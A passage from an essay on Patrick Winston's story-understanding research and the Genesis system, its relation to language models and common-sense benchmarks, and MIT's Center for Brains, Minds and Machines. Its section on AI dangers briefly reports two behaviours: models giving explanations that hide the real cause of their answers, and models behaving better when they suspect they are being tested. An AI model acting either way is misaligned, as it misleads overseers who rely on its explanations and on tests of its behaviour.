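Most of this was still true in December 2018. By then the group had prepared about 1,000 stories and written about 100 rules, and Genesis could answer what-if questions. In one story, George shoots his wife's lover, Alex, who has just pulled a knife, and Genesis identifies self-defence. If the user asks what would happen without the knife, Genesis removes it, reads the story again and identifies spiteful violence. Winston and Holmes called all such results illustrations rather than demonstrations, because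 Genesis still could not read stories written for human readers.

The papers of 2011 and 2012 include no measured comparison with human readers. *Story retrieval and comparison using concept patterns* (Krakauer, 2012) reports an initial comparison in a pilot study. Krakauer had Genesis judge how similar 15 accounts of conflicts were to each other by the concepts they shared, such as revenge, and compared the results from three versions of the method with the judgements of 11 people. The study tested how people compare stories, not what they infer while reading one.

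Winston and Holmes argued that statistical comparisons should wait until other systems had a similar range of abilities. That is reasonable for a contest between programs, but a model of human understanding should be compared with humans from the start. They also wrote that they had seen no un-human behaviour in Genesis. Yet in their graph for a gangster version of *Macbeth*, a man angers a woman by murdering her, and another woman angers herself by committing suicide. Few readers would draw either conclusion. One more "cannot" rule would probably prevent both errors, but a test with ordinary readers would have found such cases early.

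### Common sense from the Web after all

Beyond Genesis, Winston bet in these papers that depending on the Web for common sense was ill advised, because so much common sense is unlikely to be found there. His remark that nobody could build a system with a child's common sense was fair in 2012.

Winston's own group later found some support for the first point when they connected Genesis to ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge, much of it from volunteers. ConceptNet listed 43 causes of anger, including fishing, but had no equivalent of the rule that harming people angers them. His student Zhutian Yang also took about 50 usable rules about killing from ConceptNet, but adding them made no important difference to how Genesis read its test stories.

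Winston was right that people rarely write down the obvious, but a language model doesn't need it written down as a rule. The model learns by predicting the next words in an enormous number of texts, and in those texts people who get hurt often get angry. To predict well, it has to pick up the connection. Winston overlooked this way of using the Web, as did most people in 2012.

Language models can now work from the full text of a play and discuss revenge in it without anyone writing rules for them. New stories test this better than *Macbeth*, because the models were trained on the play and many essays about it. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people on tests of understanding other minds, many of which were very short stories. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but it had trouble with social blunders.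 Models have improved a lot in the two years since.

More recently, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested simple common sense in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Independent errors would account for most of this drop, since four independent answers that are each 97% reliable will all be right only about 89% of the time. None of the five failed every variant of any question, so their errors look more like carelessness than a missing piece of common sense.

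Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. Two other benchmarks also suggest that vision is a weak point. Models showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. On *StateSight* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, the most common error was misreading or wrongly reconstructing the picture, ahead of errors in reasoning.

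This supports Winston less than it first appears to. He thought common sense came largely from perception, but if a machine needed good vision to get common sense, models with poor vision would also do badly on everyday questions in text, and they don't. His claim about what engineers could build no longer holds for text and holds only partly for pictures.

Winston's claim about people could still be right, because a person may learn that kissing involves touching by imagining a kiss, even if a language model learns it from text. But language models do weaken one argument for the Strong Story Hypothesis. Winston assumed that understanding stories requires symbolic descriptions, and these models handle stories well although nobody gave them symbolic descriptions.

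Winston and Holmes had a reply ready in 2018, when they wrote that no neural network could have humanlike intelligence without "the equivalent of a symbolic abstraction layer". A defender of this claim can say that language models have learned such an equivalent by themselves. This may be true, but the claim is testable only if "equivalent" means something that researchers could look for inside a network and fail to find.

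In the same report they argued against approaching stories with huge networks, billions of parameters and very large sets of examples. Following Marr, they objected that this meant choosing the mechanism before understanding the problem. Two months later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The objection was badly timed as advice to engineers, but it is still a good point about science. Genesis also has the advantage that anyone can trace its verdict of self-defence back to the knife.

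The New Savanna post of January 2024, *Patrick Henry Winston, “The Next 50 years”*, responds directly to the essay and makes a similar distinction. Its author thought Winston was not mistaken to emphasise narrative and concept patterns, but added that neural networks could arguably not deal with either until GPT-2 or GPT-3. The author also thought Winston's dismissal of neural networks would look less wrong-headed if general intelligence turns out to need symbolic techniques.

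The two approaches could also work together. Winston and Holmes hoped other researchers would find a way to turn ordinary prose into simple English, and a language model can now do much of that. It could rewrite a real short story for Genesis, which would then draw its conclusions by rules that people can inspect. Researchers would have to check that the model had not already put those conclusions into the rewritten text.

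## The essay and MIT's Intelligence Initiative and Center for Brains, Minds and Machines

While Winston and his students were building Genesis, some of his colleagues at MIT were organising a much larger effort to understand intelligence. They began the Intelligence Initiative, or I2, in 2008 to combine AI with cognitive science and neuroscience, and launched it publicly in May 2011. Winston's essay appeared in July 2012. In September 2013 the US National Science Foundation awarded $25 million to the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), an MIT-based research centre that grew out of the Initiative.

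Winston took part in these efforts but kept his own proposal separate. In his April 2011 talk, which InfiniteMIT transcribed, he named the Initiative as one response to the field's slow progress. He then gave "my personal view" of what specifically to do, which was to ask what had made our ancestors different. A year later he included "A Personal View" in the essay's title.

### The launch in May 2011

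The launch took place at "Brains, Minds and Machines", the last of six symposia for MIT's 150th anniversary. According to MIT News' *Of minds and machines*, the symposium was "in part, a launch party" for the Initiative, which was meant to link faculty from all five of MIT's schools. Tomaso Poggio, a brain scientist and one of the organisers, opened with the symposium's thesis, as transcribed in InfiniteMIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines* (2011). He said that machines had reached human level in narrow domains such as chess but none was intelligent, and that a new round of basic research should combine computer science with the study of brains and minds.

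Winston spoke last, after Minsky, Chomsky and three others. He offered to simulate Minsky's account of the past twenty years of progress in AI, said "here it is", and then declared the simulation over. He traced the lack of progress to the 1980s and gave three causes. Two were the commercial distraction and the change in funding that he had described in April. The third, which he considered the most insidious, was the "mechanistic Balkanization" of the field. Researchers had started holding separate conferences on neural nets, genetic algorithms and probabilistic inference, and so they chose problems that suited their mechanism. Universities began to hire by mechanism too. Winston described a nightmare in which Jesus applied for a job in his department and received the standard rejection letter, with a note that the department was not looking for a theologian that year.

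His remedy was the programme he later set out in the essay, including Tattersall, Chomsky's merge, stories and the kiss. He traced the last of his five research steps to a student, who had told him that morning that building a working system was not enough, because the Romans could improve their catapults but could not understand them without Newton's mechanics. Winston said that studying stories required "naive optimism" but would at least give the next generation sharper questions.

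Poggio, who would direct the new centre, remembered the 1980s as an earlier attempt at the same goal, whereas Winston regarded them as the start of the trouble. At a later session Poggio compared enthusiasm for AI to influenza, which returns every 25 years or so. He counted the interest in neural networks around 1985 as the second outbreak and hoped for a third, partly because computers had become so powerful.

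The opening panel also exposed a disagreement about method. Steven Pinker, the chair, asked about models that learn probabilities from large amounts of data, and mentioned the work of Poggio and his fellow organiser Josh Tenenbaum. Chomsky replied that anyone who filmed enough swarming bees could predict the next swarm better than bee scientists do, without explaining anything about bees. He made an exception for statistics combined with known facts about language. For example, a program that looks for word boundaries where the next sound is hard to predict mostly finds syllables in English, but it finds words much better if it also assumes that each word has one main stress.

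In a report partly reproduced in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, Stephen Cass of *Technology Review* called the panel's assessment of recent decades harsh. He added that the panelists wanted research driven by curiosity again. Winston's complaint was therefore common among the founders of the field, but his answer differed from theirs.

### The proposal for a centre

The researchers' application for the centre is in an MIT file titled *Project Personnel*, after its first heading. They wrote it in December 2011, about seven months before the essay came out, since they mention that MIT had announced its online teaching platform MITx that month. They cite 106 works, none by Winston. His colleagues probably knew his ideas from talks and from his 2011 paper, but nothing here suggests that the essay led to the centre.

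They shared much of Winston's diagnosis. They wanted to replace "narrow systems, such as Watson and Siri" with broader ones by finding out how the brain and mind compute. They were still on good terms with the makers of narrow systems, though. Their tentative industrial partners included David Ferrucci of IBM, who had led the work on Watson, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a small company.

They divided the research into four parts, which they called thrusts:

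| Thrust | Leader | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| The infant mind | Josh Tenenbaum | Model what babies know about objects and people, and test the models on babies and robots |
| Neuronal circuits | Gabriel Kreiman | Find out how neurons in monkeys and humans recognise things and interactions |
| Vision, language and social interaction | Shimon Ullman | Build programs that answer questions about a picture as a person would |
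| Social intelligence | Nancy Kanwisher | Explain how people judge moods, aims and relationships from a few seconds of silent video |

None of the thrusts includes story understanding. The closest mention is a sentence in the summary about systems that recognise how culture influences thinking, which recalls the two readers of *Macbeth*, but no thrust develops the idea. The researchers also did not plan to look for what makes humans unique, which is the essay's main question. They planned to study monkeys for what their brains have in common with ours.

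Directed perception did much better. In Ullman's thrust, a question such as "what is the boy holding?" would trigger a series of visual steps chosen to answer it. The researchers cited Ullman's 1984 paper on visual routines, the idea Winston used for his map of Africa. Winston's task in this thrust was to combine language and vision so that a program could understand a question and respond to it.

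The two plans also differ on the role of social life. Winston thought that it amplified abilities that depended on an inner language. MIT's proposal places it at the core of intelligence, and the researchers wrote that social interactions had driven much of the brain's evolution.

The greatest difference is that all four thrusts shared a platform of machine learning and probabilistic modelling. Winston had complained about communities that form around mechanisms, but seven months later he was on a team that had chosen its mechanisms in advance. He could have answered that the thrusts were about problems, and that the platform was meant to keep the specialists working together.

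Probabilistic programming, one part of the platform, was closer to symbolic AI than its name suggests, because a probabilistic program is a readable description of how events come about, including the role of chance. To work out why someone is walking around a wall, a researcher writes a program in which a person has a goal and tends to take the easiest route to it. The computer then calculates which goals would make the observed walk most likely. The same method covers motives such as helping, which a program can represent by having A gain whenever B does. Genesis could only propose anger as a possible motive for Macduff's actions, whereas a probabilistic program could compare anger with other motives and give a probability for each.

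The researchers took the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person, as their working definition of intelligence. Winston saw little value in it. In his 2015 lecture at the centre's summer course, he said that he had read Turing's paper about twenty times and that it was not really about the test. By his count, Turing spent three pages on the test and ten on objections to thinking machines. Winston thought that Turing had included a definition because mathematicians feel obliged to, and that "intelligence" was too broad a word to need one.

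The centre's version of the Turing test was stricter than the original. At a panel in December 2014, recorded in the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines' *The Road to Intelligence* (2014), Poggio said that a system should answer questions about a scene, such as what a girl in it is thinking about a boy, and that researchers should also explain how neurons produce the answers, so fooling a judge would not be enough. He also mentioned "making a little story about what's happening there", so stories had a small part in the centre's aims.

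### Winston at the centre

Winston was coordinator for research in the proposal, and the organisation chart puts the thrusts, the postdoctoral programme and faculty exchanges under him. But the committee that would decide the direction of research was to consist of the director, the associate directors and the leaders of the thrusts, so his post did not automatically give him a vote on what the others studied. By 2014 Poggio was introducing him as a member of the centre's management. Winston also published his 2014 memo on Genesis in the centre's series, so story understanding did continue there as his group's work.

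At the 2014 panel, Winston gave his fullest account of what he wanted from a model of the mind. A model could succeed as engineering, or its errors could reveal something about the problem. He preferred models that behaved as a person would given the same information, and that relied on the same clues. To illustrate the point about clues, he told an old and possibly legendary story about a program that seemed to recognise tanks perfectly, until someone noticed that all the tank photographs were dark and all the others sunny. He most valued models that used the same kind of algorithm as people, on machinery that neurons could plausibly provide.

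Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, was on the same panel. Winston said that he thought about each of Hinton's talks for a year, and that this time he would think about how to connect Hinton's work with sequences and stories. He also suggested that somebody attach a camera to a small child, though he supposed that a professor who tried it would be arrested. The camera would collect ten million pictures to test whether a neural network could learn from them to name things.

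In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University did something very similar. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with the words spoken nearby. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. By Winston's standards, this is more interesting than a better score from a network trained on the whole Web, because this network learned from the kind of information a child gets. The result does not show that the child learns in the same way.

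### What he said about the dangers of AI

At the same panel, Winston called talk of AI's danger "a wild exaggeration". He ranked the danger fourth or fifth on his list, well behind engineered pandemics, nuclear war and environmental collapse. He gave no argument for the ranking in his five minutes. Hinton later came to a very different view. In 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the risks, and signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

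By August 2015 Winston was giving the dangers of AI more attention. The dangers, and what to do about them, were the last of five key questions on the slides he showed at the summer course. The alarm still amused him. Philosophers had once told him that AI was impossible, and now the entrepreneur Elon Musk was saying that "we are summoning the demon".

Winston worried more that people would credit machines with understanding they did not have. A program of the time had captioned a photograph "a group of young people playing a game of frisbee". He suspected it would have written the same about pensioners, since it contained no knowledge of youth or play. He called this "parasitic semantics", because the intelligence comes from the reader of the caption. He also showed a picture of a school bus that a neural network no longer recognised after someone changed a few pixels too slightly for a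 person to notice.

Winston argued that any system we depend on must be able to explain itself in our terms. A program that reports seeing a school bus should also give its reasons. His example was Genesis, which could describe its own steps in its inner language and then read that description as a story about itself.

This is sensible advice, but it works better for Genesis than for later systems. Genesis builds its explanation from the rules it has used, whereas a language model can produce a fluent explanation that leaves out the real cause of its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, and they justified wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Even a truthful explanation doesn't make a system safe, because someone still has to read it in time and be able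 to stop the system.

Winston also made a suggestion he called whimsical, that if machines became really smart, we should run them in a long and realistic simulation before turning them loose. He added that perhaps we are such a simulation ourselves, in which case "it's not going very well". AI companies now routinely test models in simulated workplaces before release. Winston's remark about us also suggests a weakness of these tests, since a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better than it otherwise would.

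### What the centre found

Two results from the centre's researchers each bear on one of the essay's questions. The first concerns the ability to make new ideas out of old parts. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published a probabilistic program that learns handwritten characters. It represents each character as a set of instructions for drawing it, which specify the strokes and the relations between them. In one test, the program was given a single example of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among twenty from that alphabet. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best neural network tested. When the program drew its own versions of a character, judges could hardly tell them from versions drawn by people.

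The program does well on Winston's list because it needs as few examples as a person and relies on the same clue, how a hand would have made the marks. It also shows that structured descriptions and probabilities can work together. But the researchers built in the idea of strokes, much as Winston's group built in the rules about killing and anger, and drawing a letter is much simpler than understanding a story.

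The second result is about what humans share with other primates. In 2017 Julia Sliwa and Winrich Freiwald scanned macaques' brains while the animals watched videos of other monkeys and of objects. They found a network, mostly in the front of the brain, that responded only when monkeys in the video interacted with each other. It lies roughly where humans have areas for thinking about other people's minds, and Sliwa and Freiwald suggested that it is an evolutionary forerunner of that ability. The finding contributes to the half of the essay's programme that Winston left unfinished. It also fits his view that social abilities came before symbols, although a similar location in the brain does not prove a similar computation.

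Neither study tests the Strong Story Hypothesis, and the centre never organised its research around doing so.

### After the grant

The Initiative did not last as a separate programme. The researchers had planned in 2011 for the centre's seminars to replace the Initiative's weekly talks. In 2018 the National Science Foundation renewed the centre's grant for a second five years, bringing it to the foundation's ten-year limit for such centres. Winston died in July 2019, a year into the second term. The centre continued after the foundation's funding ended, and Poggio's group was still publishing under its name in 2025.

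In February 2018, MIT's president, Rafael Reif, announced a larger successor, the Quest for Intelligence. Its aim was to explain human intelligence in engineering terms and use that explanation to build better machines. It began with two branches, one for the science and one to spread AI tools to other fields across MIT. The Quest is now part of MIT's college of computing and is named after its donors, the Siegel family.
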